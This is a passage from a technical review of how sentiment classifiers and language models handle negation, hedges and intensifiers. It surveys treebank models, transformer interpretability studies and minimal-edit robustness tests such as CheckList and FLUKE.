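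Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) point out in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* that bag-of-words models can do well on long documents, where a few words such as "awesome" are enough to determine the sentiment. Single sentences are harder, and when they wrote, accuracy at classifying them as positive or negative had not passed 80% for several years.

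### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank and its network

Socher and colleagues built the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a training dataset that shows how each modifier affects sentiment. They used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to divide 10,662 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews into 215,154 phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions. The raters saw the phrases in random order, so the rest of the sentence could not influence them. SST-2 is the two-label version of the dataset.

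A recursive neural network represents each word as a vector, called an embedding, and combines vectors two at a time, following the grammar of the sentence. For "not very good", it combines "very" with "good" and then combines "not" with the result. A small classifier predicts the sentiment from the vector at each stage.

An earlier recursive network computed the vector p of a phrase from the vectors b and c of its two parts:

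p = tanh(W[b; c]).

Here [b; c] is the vectors b and c joined end to end, W is a table of learned weights, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps each number between −1 and 1. The input to tanh is again a weighted sum. If each vector were a single number, the formula would be tanh(w₁b + w₂c), and raising b would move the result in the same direction whatever c was. With longer vectors and several steps, tanh can produce interactions between b and c, but only indirectly.

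Socher and colleagues therefore added products to the formula. Their recursive neural tensor network multiplies every pair of numbers from the joined vectors and gives each product a learned weight. With single numbers instead of vectors, this becomes

p = tanh(v₁b² + v₂bc + v₃c² + w₁b + w₂c).

The term v₂bc has the same function as s × n in the example above. The network uses the same weights for every pair of words, so it does not need a separate rule for each modifier.

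Accuracy in classifying sentences as positive or negative rose from 80% to 85.4%. With five labels, from very negative to very positive, the network labeled 80.7% of all phrases correctly, 9.7 percentage points more than models that ignored word order. Many of those phrases were short and neutral.

The researchers also tested the network on positive and negative sentences and their negated versions. In line with the human ratings, negation should make a positive sentence negative but only has to make a negative sentence less negative. They report that only the tensor network captured both effects accurately. It also handled negators far from the sentiment word. In "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor", nine words separate "doesn't" from "intelligent", but the network still labelled "intelligent humor" positive and the whole sentence negative.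 It also learned from the labels alone that the part of a sentence after "but" dominates, which is a fixed rule in VADER.

The main drawback is the amount of labeling required, about 645,000 individual ratings. Without the phrase labels, the network loses much of its advantage. *Linguistically Regularized LSTM for Sentiment Classification* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that its five-label accuracy on sentences was 43.4% when trained only on whole-sentence labels, compared with 45.7% with phrase labels.

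### A matrix for each negator and intensifier

Qian and colleagues tried to get the same benefit from sentence labels and a list of modifiers. They used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier words. One version reads backward from the end of the sentence, because modifiers usually come before the word they modify. In "not an interesting movie", it reads "interesting" before "not", so they could compare the predicted sentiment before and after each modifier.

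They gave every negator and intensifier its own matrix T, a small table of learned numbers. If p is the predicted distribution over the labels before the model reads the modifier, the distribution afterwards should be close to

softmax(T × p).

During training, the model pays a penalty if the two distributions differ by more than a set margin. With two labels and a positive probability of x, the formula gives a new logit of

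u(1 − x) + vx,

where u and v depend on the modifier. If u = 0 and v = −2, for example, "not" turns a certainly negative phrase into a neutral one, with a positive probability of 0.5, and a certainly positive phrase into a negative one at 0.12. A single word weight cannot do this. Like the hand-written rules, the formula has trouble with "never better", but the LSTM can depart from it for such phrases, at the price of the penalty.

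The model also had penalties for other words, such as non-sentiment words, which should leave the prediction almost unchanged. The table shows the effect on sentences with a negator or intensifier. In the first two rows, "matrix penalty" refers to the penalty for negators, and in the last two, it refers to the penalty for intensifiers.

| Sentences | Ordinary LSTM | All penalties except the matrix penalty | All penalties |
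|---|---|---|---|
| With negators, two labels | 72.0% | 74.2% | 78.5% |
| With negators, five labels | 39.8% | 41.6% | 44.4% |
| With intensifiers, two labels | 83.2% | 85.2% | 87.1% |
| With intensifiers, five labels | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.2% |

The matrices account for more than half of the gain on negated sentences, but the model's two-label accuracy on those sentences was still below its 82.1% on the full test set.

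To see what intensifiers did, Qian and colleagues counted the phrases whose predicted label changed when "most" preceded them.

| Label before "most" | Label after "most" | Phrases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | very negative | 21 | most irresponsible picture |
| positive | very positive | 21 | most famous author |
| neutral | negative | 13 | most plain |
| neutral | positive | 12 | most closely |

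The word "most" moved some phrases up the sentiment scale and others down, so its effect must depend on the rest of the phrase. Many other phrases kept their label. Some of these were already at the end of the scale, and in others, such as "most of us", "most" does not intensify anything. The researchers count "most vital" and "most resonant film" as failures.

### A direction for sentiment inside transformers

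BERT and the prompted models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and gives each one a vector, which it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. How much information attention brings from one token to another depends on products of numbers from the two tokens, so interactions between tokens are built into the design.

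In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024; first released in 2023 as *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for sentiment in these vectors. They wrote simple reviews of the form "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it" and recorded the vector at the adjective. The vectors for positive and negative adjectives formed two groups, and the line between the groups' centres gave a sentiment direction. Two other methods found almost the same direction. A vector's position along this direction is a single number, which the researchers call the sentiment activation. A direction fitted to 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives also separated positive from negative words in a French translation of Harry Potter.

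Negation changes this number as the text passes through the layers. In "You never fail", the word "fail" starts out negative in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and becomes positive after a few layers. In "I don't like you", "like" changes from positive to negative. The researchers tested 27 such examples, and the sign flipped in 96% to 100% of them, depending on how they had found the direction. The flipped value was typically 69% to 107% as large as the original, where 100% would be an exact reversal. The examples were few, short and clear, but they show a model changing the sentiment of the word itself instead of storing "not" and "like" separately until the end.

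A direction can match sentiment without affecting what the model does. Tigges and colleagues tested for an effect by swapping only the positions of a positive and a negative text along the sentiment direction. In Pythia-1.4b, the most effective direction reversed the prediction for every simple review but for only 53.5% of Treebank sentences. The direction from the group centres reversed 72.7% of the simple reviews and 14.8% of the Treebank sentences, and a random direction reversed almost none. A direction found in template sentences therefore captures only part of how the model handles real ones.

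They also used ablation, which removes information from a model to see what depends on it. If h is a token's vector and d the sentiment direction with length 1, the simplest form replaces h with

h − (h · d)d,

which sets the sentiment activation to zero and leaves the rest of the vector alone. Removing the direction from all tokens lowered accuracy on Treebank sentences from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full effect, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model apparently collects the sentiment of a clause at the comma and uses it later. The researchers found the same at full stops and names, and call it the "summarization motif".

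This makes punctuation an interesting minimal edit. However, the ablation removes only the information stored at the comma and leaves the comma in place, so we can't infer from it whether deleting a comma would change the score. Without the comma, the model might collect the same information at another token.

Later studies support the main result with other models and other ways of finding the direction. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) derived a positive-to-negative axis from nine emotions and removed it from three models. Accuracy at identifying sentiment fell in all three, by 37.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions never lowered it by more than 0.88 points. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) pushed vectors along several directions and found that one learned from sentiment labels changed the models' sentiment predictions most. Directions for individual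 emotions also changed predictions, perhaps because they overlap with the sentiment direction. In related work, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A single direction probably does not capture all the sentiment a model represents. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a shared sentiment direction and further differences that depend on how a text uses the sentiment. After the full ablation by Tigges and colleagues, accuracy was still 12 points above chance, which also suggests that their model stores some sentiment outside the ablated direction.

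### When "not" has an effect but the answer stays the same

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of how transformers handle "not", but it tested facts, not sentiment judgements. It used six open-weight base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The models completed sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a".

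The researchers wrote 162 questions in four forms each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ by one word, such as "indeed" or "not", which changes the correct answer, for example from "frog" to "dog". A model is right if it gives the correct answer a higher logit than the other answer. It is sensitive to "not" if the negated prompt raises the logit of "dog" relative to "frog". For example, if the logit of "frog" is 5 points higher than that of "dog" with "indeed" and 1 point higher with "not", the model is sensitive but still wrong on the negated prompt.

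| Model | Accuracy without "not" | Accuracy with "not" | Sensitivity | Accuracy with "not" after disabling late attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

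"Not" almost always moved the logits in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the models ignored the word about half the time.

Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to attention in the later layers, which favours words that often occur with "amphibian", whether or not the prompt contains "not". To disable this attention, they let the last token of the prompt draw information only from itself and from the first token, which carries no meaning, in every layer from a chosen one onward. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, but about a third of the answers were still wrong. They report the result for the best starting layer, so the gain is probably somewhat larger than it would be on new prompts.

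The training history of OLMo 2 suggests that accuracy near 50% reflects a bias rather than guessing. The model's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose again and levelled off. It apparently learned which words go together before it learned how "not" changes the answer.

The researchers then followed successful negation through Llama 3.1 and Mistral:

1. In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell from the vector at "amphibian" whether "not" came before it.
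2. In the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama, attention passes a combined meaning to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", this favours "solid", and for "not in Asia" it favours "America".
3. The same layers also make words related to the negated term less likely, but this effect is weaker.
4. Later MLPs raise the logits of specific answers that fit the combined meaning.

For the second step, another language model found words that fitted the negated phrase in more than 80% of the examples, and it found signs of the third step in more than 30%. The 80% figure is fairly generous, since an example counted if one suitable word was among the ten most favoured in any of nine layers. Evidence for the last step is thinner because the researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found a component they could interpret in 8.

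It is unclear how much of this applies to sentiment. "Not an amphibian" leaves thousands of possible answers, while a sentiment classifier has only two or three labels. Fine-tuned classifiers have also seen many correctly labelled negated sentences, and BERT labelled most negated sentences correctly in La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's tests. The difference between sensitivity and accuracy should still apply, because it follows from how any classifier picks a label. When a classifier keeps the positive label for "not good", its logits show whether "not" had no effect or too small an effect to change the label.

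### Repeated answers in newer models

Models trained to follow instructions make similar errors. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then added a negator. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so some models may have treated "not" as a mistake, although the researchers checked that the questions were grammatical and clear.

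The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues found that "not" changes the vector at the end of the prompt in much the same way for every question. In Gemma 3 12B, subtracting this average change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. In later layers, the change weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris". If the original answer has strong support, the change can be too small to overturn it.

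This resembles the fixed-shift rule for sentiment in SO-CAL, which leaves "not excellent" slightly positive. Factual questions cannot show whether sentiment classifiers fail more often on strongly positive texts for this reason.

Yoon and colleagues emphasize suppressing the original answer more than Zhou and colleagues do, perhaps because their tasks differ. "Not a gas" brings to mind "solid" or "liquid", but "not the capital of Spain" brings to mind no particular city, so the model has less of a combined meaning to build.

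Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) show in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* that one direction can control negation for many different verbs. They computed the direction by averaging the differences between a model's vectors for 150 pairs of sentences, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". Adding a multiple of this average while a model translated an English sentence put a negation into the translation in 87% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Subtracting it removed a negation in 77% to 95% of cases. Directions computed from English sentences also worked on Vietnamese, French and Chinese sentences, though less reliably in some models.

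Adding the same vector everywhere can negate a sentence because the model still has many layers to run after the addition, and these can combine the signal for "not" with whatever verb is there. Adding the same weight for "not" fails in the bag-of-words model because the sum is already the final score.

### Rewording and political stance

Negation should change a model's answer, but many other rewrites should not. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, tested both kinds on 239 political statements. Stance here means how far a model agrees with a statement, not the sentiment of the text. Two types of rewrite reversed the meaning, one with "not" and the other with an opposite such as "unable". Four kept it, for example by changing active voice to passive or "request" to "make a request".

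Four open-weight models each rated every version 30 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers kept only pairs in which the model clearly leaned towards agreeing or disagreeing on each version, and counted how often the two answers were inconsistent. They call this the "flip rate", although for rewrites that reverse the meaning, it counts answers that did not flip.

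| Model | Inconsistent pairs, lowest to highest rate across the six types |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.5% to 27.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% to 19.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% to 23.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% to 14.3% |

The larger models look more consistent, but they also gave fewer clear answers. Gemma 3 12B gave a clear answer in only slightly more than half of cases, while the smaller Gemma almost always did. Some of the larger models' advantage may come from excluding the statements on which they gave no clear answer.

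The ratings also show smaller changes. In Gemma 3 4B, a rewrite with the same meaning typically moved the answer by 0.63 to 1.23 points on the seven-point scale, while asking the same question again moved it by 0.24 to 0.42. Most of the movement therefore came from oversensitivity to wording rather than random variation. Switching to a different statement moved the answer by 2.10 to 2.31 points.

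To find where the change arises, Huang and colleagues used activation patching, a form of causal tracing. They ran a model on the original statement and stored its vectors. Then they ran it on the rewritten statement, replaced one component's output at the last token with the stored vector, and measured how far the answers moved back towards the original. Patching the middle and late layers restored the original answers best.

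Part of this result follows from the method, because the model computes its answer from the last token's vector after the final layer, so replacing that whole vector must restore the original answer completely. Replacing the vector in the middle layers also works well, which is more informative because it suggests that the last token has already received much of what distinguishes the two wordings. The two statements often differ in length, so the researchers did not patch earlier tokens, and the experiment does not locate the words where the difference begins.

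### Hedges and intensifiers

The negation studies by Zhou et al., Yoon et al. and Nguyen et al. do not trace how a transformer processes "may", "probably" or "very", and neither does the work on stance. The counts for "most" from Qian et al. come from an older kind of network and cover only its predicted labels.

A researcher could apply the same methods to hedges by recording the vector at "good" in "it is good" and "it may be good" and comparing the two positions along the sentiment direction. If the hedge affects the model as it affects human readers, the vector from "it may be good" should be closer to neutral. A model might instead store the doubt along a separate direction and leave the sentiment activation unchanged. A classifier that used only the sentiment direction would then give both sentences the same score.

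## What minimal-edit tests have found

Most tests of small edits examine only the classifier's outputs, comparing its labels before and after an edit with the labels that people consider correct. Researchers differ in how they write the edits, decide whether each one changed the sentiment, and count errors. Published error rates for negation range from under 3% to 100%, depending on the classifier and the sentence.

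### Edits written to cause errors

In the 2017 Build It Break It contest, some teams built sentiment classifiers and others tried to break them. The breakers took sentences from film reviews and made a small change to each one. An original sentence and its edited version "broke" a classifier if it labelled one correctly and the other incorrectly.

In *Breaking NLP*, Mahler, Cheung and colleagues describe 99 pairs that broke the contest's six classifiers 72.6% of the time on average. The table shows some of their most effective edits, with the labels the team chose.

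| Original wording | Edited wording | Correct label | Classifiers wrong on the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| has not quite brought it off | has quite brought it off | negative → positive | 4 of 6 |
| a remarkably convincing examination | a remarkably unconvincing examination | positive → negative | 4 of 6 |
| made me laugh harder than any movie | made me laugh less than any movie | positive → negative | 6 of 6 |
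| just too dumb to make the grade | just dumb enough to make the grade | negative → positive | 5 of 6 |
| could have been a family blockbuster | should have been a family blockbuster | negative → positive | 5 of 6 |
| I think it's a sweet film | I think it's a film | positive → negative | 5 of 6 |

The sentiment changed in 87 of the 99 pairs and stayed the same in 12. A pair counts as broken when a classifier gets exactly one of its two sentences right. Random guessing would break 50% of the pairs, while a classifier that ignored every edit would break all 87 changed pairs and none of the others, or 88%. The real classifiers broke 72.6%, which is closer to the rate for ignoring the edits than to the rate for guessing.

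The results for individual pairs also point to undersensitivity. Of the 87 changed pairs, 72 caused more than half of the classifiers to fail, while none of the 12 unchanged pairs did.

Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017), in *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, found that most errors came from words that express a judgement but are neither positive nor negative on their own, such as "hardly", "supposedly" and "too". Most classifiers correctly gave a positive label to a sentence that called one film "more measured and classy" than others. When the team inserted "hardly" before "more", only about half of the classifiers changed their label to negative. Almost all the classifiers missed the change from "is a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation" to "could have been a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation".

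The last edit uses "could have been", which is close to "would have been". In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's phrase ratings, "would have been" lowered the scores of positive words more than any other modal did. In a review, "could have been" usually implies that the film fell short, so a negative label is reasonable.

These results do not estimate how often a classifier fails on ordinary edits, because the breakers wrote sentences they expected to cause errors. The breakers also judged the sentiment themselves. Mahler and colleagues did not test the differences between types of edit for statistical significance, partly because they did not know whether their examples were typical of hard cases.

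### Why ordinary test sentences hide the problem

About 18% of the sentences in the SST-2 validation set contain a negator, and fine-tuned classifiers label most of them correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues measured 91.5% accuracy on these sentences for BERT and 93.9% for RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind. Both classifiers did much worse on some of the negated sentences in CheckList.

Besides its invariance and directional tests, CheckList has tests made from templates. One template has gaps for a negator, a positive verb and a thing. The program fills the gaps with every combination of words from its lists, which yields sentences such as "I didn't love the food." People choose the words and the correct label for the template, so they don't have to label each sentence. The table shows the share of sentences each classifier got wrong. The first three classifiers are commercial services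 as of November 2019.

| Example | Correct label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
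| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | negative (positive or neutral if the question is negative) | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 54.8% |

The position of the negator made a large difference. BERT handled "not poor" fairly well but failed on most sentences in which the negator came at the end or far from the sentiment word. These results are error rates for single sentences, with no comparison to the same sentences without the negator, so they don't show whether the classifier ignored "not" or responded too weakly to it.

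*Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (2019) suggests why accuracy on ordinary negated sentences can be so much higher. The researchers trained four classifiers, including BERT and a bag-of-words model, on six collections of English sentences from news, reviews and social media, then gathered the 1,113 test sentences that all four got wrong. About a quarter (277) had incorrect labels, which left 836 real errors.

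Negation occurred in 97 of the 836 sentences. The researchers compared the negated sentences that the classifiers got right with those they got wrong, and checked whether the negator applied to the sentiment word. In "I didn't see it in the cinema, but it's a great film," for example, "didn't" does not apply to "great". The negator did not apply to the sentiment word in 80% of the negated sentences that the classifiers got right, but in only 25% of those they got wrong.

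A classifier can do well on ordinary negated sentences while ignoring most negators. Ignoring them doesn't help on minimal edits and templates, where the negator usually changes the sentiment.

The average distance between negator and sentiment word hardly differed between the two groups, at 2.5 words in the correct sentences and 2.7 in the incorrect ones. This is consistent with the CheckList results, because long gaps like the one in the Tuesday example are probably too rare in ordinary text to affect the average much.

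Even careful testing can miss such faults. Microsoft's team already had its own benchmark for negation, and customers had reported bugs in the service for years. In about five hours with CheckList, the team still found many bugs it had not known about. Its new tests included sentences with implicit negation, such as "I wish it was good."

### Counting errors over pairs

Accuracy alone is a poor summary of results on pairs. Suppose every pair consists of a positive sentence and its negative edit, and a classifier gives both sentences the same label. It gets one sentence right in each pair, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. But it never gets both right, while random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

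Contrast sets, a test format from 2020, measure consistency as well as accuracy. Experts make small edits to existing test examples, such as film reviews, that usually change the correct label. Consistency is the share of examples for which the classifier labels every version correctly. With one edit per review, a classifier that is right on 90% of the originals and 80% of the edited reviews has a consistency between 70% and 80%. It is 80% if the classifier also fails on the edited version of every review it originally got wrong, and 70% if it never gets both versions of a review wrong.

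Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, use a different measure, which they call unrobustness. Let oᵢ be 1 if the classifier labels the original sentence in pair i correctly and 0 if not, and let mᵢ be the same for the edited sentence. For N pairs, the unrobustness score is

U = (100 / N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|.

A pair adds to the score if the classifier is right on one sentence and wrong on the other, so U is the same quantity as the break rate in Build It Break It. These four invented pairs cover every possibility:

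| Original and edited sentence | Correct labels | Classifier's labels | o | m | Adds to U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The film is good." / "The film is not good." | positive / negative | positive / negative | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "The film is funny." / "The film is seldom funny." | positive / negative | positive / positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "The ending is a killer." / "The ending is no killer." | positive / negative | negative / negative | 0 | 1 | 1 |
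| "The stunts are sick." / "The stunts are not sick." | positive / negative | negative / positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four pairs count toward U, so U is 50%. Accuracy is 50% on both the original and the edited sentences, so comparing the two would suggest that the edits had no effect. Consistency is 25%, because only the first pair has both sentences classified correctly.

The third pair counts against the classifier, even though its answer went from wrong to right, because it gave the same answer twice and the edit made that answer correct. Otmakhova and colleagues argue that such a classifier depends on the wording instead of understanding the content. The fourth pair doesn't count against it, although both answers are wrong, because the classifier changed its label when it should have.

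With only two labels, U is the sum of undersensitivity (missed flips) and oversensitivity (unwarranted flips), so it does not show how much each contributes.

### Negation compared with other edits

FLUKE covers 17 types of edit and six tasks. For sentiment, Otmakhova and colleagues drew random test sentences from SST-2 and had GPT-4o edit them, aiming for about 100 valid pairs per type. The negation edits include "not", words such as "none" and "seldom", opposites such as "fearless" for "afraid", and double negation such as "not unafraid". The researchers discarded edits that changed more characters than expected.

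Four recruited raters then checked whether each edit followed the instructions and read fluently. Across the classification tasks, 73% of negation edits passed. In a second round, raters judged the sentiment of each edited sentence without knowing the original label. The correct label changed in only 53% of the negated sentences, since some negations, such as double negation, can leave the sentiment as it was.

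The table gives U for four types of edit, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 are fine-tuned classifiers. The other five are prompted models, which the researchers asked to answer 1 for positive or 0 for negative.

| Model | Negation | Added sentiment word | Synonym or related change | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 22.9% (15.6–32.3) | 19.0% (12.5–27.8) | 6.0% (2.8–12.5) | 4.0% (1.6–9.8) |
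| GPT-2 | 20.8% (13.9–30.0) | 16.0% (10.1–24.4) | 6.0% (2.8–12.5) | 4.0% (1.6–9.8) |
| T5 | 25.0% (17.4–34.5) | 12.0% (7.0–19.8) | 5.0% (2.2–11.2) | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 16.7% (10.5–25.4) | 14.0% (8.5–22.1) | 4.0% (1.6–9.8) | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 17.7% (11.4–26.5) | 15.0% (9.3–23.3) | 4.0% (1.6–9.8) | 6.0% (2.8–12.5) |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.6% (9.7–24.2) | 16.0% (10.1–24.4) | 2.0% (0.6–7.0) | 3.0% (1.0–8.5) |
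| GPT-5 | 16.7% (10.5–25.4) | 11.0% (6.3–18.6) | 1.0% (0.2–5.4) | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.7% (11.4–26.5) | 10.0% (5.5–17.4) | 5.0% (2.2–11.2) | 0% |

The paper reports an interval of 0 to 0, which is too narrow, wherever a model made no errors. The standard formula that reproduces the paper's other intervals gives 0% to 3.7% for no errors in 100 pairs.

Every model had far more trouble with negation than with spelling or synonyms. The "synonym" column also includes broader and narrower terms, idioms and invented words, so plain synonyms may cause even fewer errors. The test used ordinary replacements, and error rates can be much higher when testers search for the word that causes the most errors.

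The prompted models did slightly better on negation than the fine-tuned ones, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. The percentages fit a total of 96 pairs, so BERT's 22.9% corresponds to 22 pairs and GPT-5's 16.7% to 16. Their confidence intervals overlap widely. Because all models judged the same pairs, a pair-by-pair comparison could test the difference better than comparing totals.

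A classifier whose label never changed after a negation edit would have a U of about 53%, because the correct label changed that often. If that rate applies to these 96 pairs, the label should have flipped in about 51 of them. Even if all of BERT's errors were missed flips, its 22 errors would be 43% of those 51, and GPT-5 would have missed at most 31%. All eight models therefore responded correctly to more than half of the edits that reversed the sentiment. This is much better than the results in Build It Break It, but the breakers there were looking for sentences that would cause errors.

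The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, ran at a setting that allows random variation between answers. This probably explains little of their 17% on negation, since neither model made any errors of this kind on the spelling edits. Warning GPT-5 that an edit had introduced negation did not change its score on these pairs.

Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. Otmakhova and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems. From the smallest model to the largest, U for spelling fell from 10% to 2%, but U for negation fell only from 22% to 18%. They did not repeat this comparison for sentiment.

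Adding a sentiment word, as in changing "She turns her down" to "She coldly turns her down", caused nearly as many errors as negation. For sentiment, the paper lists changes in the correct label only under negation, so most of these errors are apparently oversensitivity, where the prediction flips when it should not. But a strong enough word can change the sentiment of a short sentence, so some of the flips may be defensible.

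### Disputed labels

All of these error rates depend on labels that a careful reader could reject. Mahler and colleagues changed "This is one of the worst movies of the year" to "This is not one of the worst movies of the year" and labelled both sentences negative. No classifier failed on this pair. CheckList labels "The food is not poor" positive or neutral, so a classifier that ignores "not" would label the film sentence correctly but not the food sentence. Mahler and colleagues suspect that the classifiers just reacted to "worst movies of the year", and say they should have left out such pairs.

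Their positive label for "should have been a family blockbuster" is also debatable. They presumably took it to mean that the film deserved more success, but it could also be a complaint that the film wasted its potential, which is how most people would understand "should have been a great movie".

Independent raters reduce this problem but don't remove it. Their agreement on the negated sentences in FLUKE was 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After the researchers removed careless raters, some sentences had only two answers left. When those two differed, the researchers used the answer from the rater who had done better on the check questions.

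Five quite different prompted models all had a U between 15.6% and 17.7% on negation, or 15 to 17 pairs. These totals don't show whether the models failed on mostly the same pairs. If they did, some of those pairs may have doubtful labels; if not, the failures are more clearly the models' errors.

FLUKE also let raters label an edited sentence neutral, and the researchers rejected sentences that raters labeled this way. This keeps unclear cases out of a two-label test, but it also removes edits that weaken an opinion until little of it is left.

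### Hedges, downtoners and intensifiers

FLUKE does not test adding "may" or replacing "very" with "fairly", and its method would miss much of the effect of these edits anyway. In the phrase ratings, "would have been" made "good" almost neutral, so raters would probably call such a sentence neutral and the researchers would discard it. "Might be" only halved the rating of "good", so the correct label would stay positive and a classifier that ignored "might" would pass.

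Comparing only labels can miss substantial changes in a classifier's output. Suppose "The food is good" has a logit of 3 and "not" lowers it by 6, to −3. In the human ratings, modals moved positive words about a third as far as negators did, so suppose "might be" lowers the logit by 2, to 1, which leaves the label positive.

| Sentence | Logit | Probability of the positive label | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
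| The food is good. | 3 | 0.95 | positive |
| The food might be good, if the classifier responds | 1 | 0.73 | positive |
| The food might be good, if the classifier ignores "might" | 3 | 0.95 | positive |
| The food is not good. | −3 | 0.05 | negative |

Both classifiers get every label right. Only the score reveals that one of them missed the hedge.

Some tests do check the score. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) describes tests for intensifiers such as "really" and "very" and for downtoners such as "somewhat" and "kinda". *ER-Test* (2022), a paper on using explanations to train classifiers, reports results for both kinds of edit on sentences about flights. For what appears to be the classifier trained without explanations, the failure rate was 2.13% (±1.63) for added intensifiers and 23.85% (±7.18) for added downtoners.

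If a failure means the same here as in CheckList's other directional tests, adding a word like "somewhat" would have made the sentiment stronger, by more than 0.1, in almost a quarter of cases. One possible reason is that reviewers often use such words when they are disappointed. A classifier that had learned to treat "somewhat" as mildly negative would correctly lower the score of "somewhat good", but it would also lower the score of "somewhat bad", which should move up towards neutral.

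The 2.13% failure rate for intensifiers doesn't show that "very" had any effect, because under the same rule a classifier passes even if its score doesn't move at all. Failure rates for downtoners ranged from 16.67% to 66.27% depending on the training method, while those for intensifiers stayed between 1.40% and 3.27%.

A trained model can learn that downtoners weaken a word. Strohm and Klinger trained one to recognise emotions in tweets, with separate weights for emotion words with and without modifiers. The weights linking words to their usual emotion were lower after downtoners than for unmodified words, and lower still after negators. They describe downtoners as partly a "light version" of negation, which fits the human ratings of words such as "fairly". These are average weights for emotions, so they give little evidence of how a sentiment score changes when someone adds a downtoner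 to a particular sentence.

*Sentiment analysis is not solved!* provides some indirect evidence. Its 836 difficult sentences include 79 with intensifiers, 38 with modality and 13 with downtoners. These counts don't show which of the three is hardest, because they leave out the sentences of each type that the classifiers got right. Of the 79 sentences with intensifiers, 71 contain one other than "very", such as "incredibly" or "super", so rarer intensifiers may be harder.

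The same researchers trained BERT in two ways, on whole sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and on its labelled phrases, and compared its accuracy on the difficult sentences.

| Sentences with | Trained on whole sentences | Trained on phrases |
|---|---|---|
| negation | 23.9% | 38.6% |
| intensifiers | 13.9% | 31.9% |
| downtoners | 7.7% | 23.1% |
| modality | 20.0% | 22.9% |
| polarity shifters such as "reject" | 33.3% | 24.4% |

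Phrase labels seem to have helped with intensifiers and negation but hardly with modality. For downtoners, the number of correct sentences rose from one to three out of 13. Part of the improvement was also to be expected, because the researchers had selected sentences that BERT got wrong. The version trained on whole sentences therefore had an accuracy of zero on those from the Treebank, and almost any change in training would have raised it.

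None of these tests reports how much "may", "probably" or "fairly" changes the score of an otherwise identical sentence, in either a fine-tuned classifier or a prompted model. The newest models in the sentiment tests are from 2025. Yoon and colleagues tested newer models with "not", but on factual questions.

A researcher with access to a classifier's logits could measure the effect of a hedge directly by scoring the same sentences with "is", "may be" and "is not". The average change from "is" to "may be", divided by the average change from "is" to "is not", would be zero for a classifier that ignores the hedge. In the human ratings of positive words, the corresponding figure for modals is about a third, although a classifier's figure need not match it exactly because logits measure the odds of a label.

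## How attribution methods assign a score to individual words

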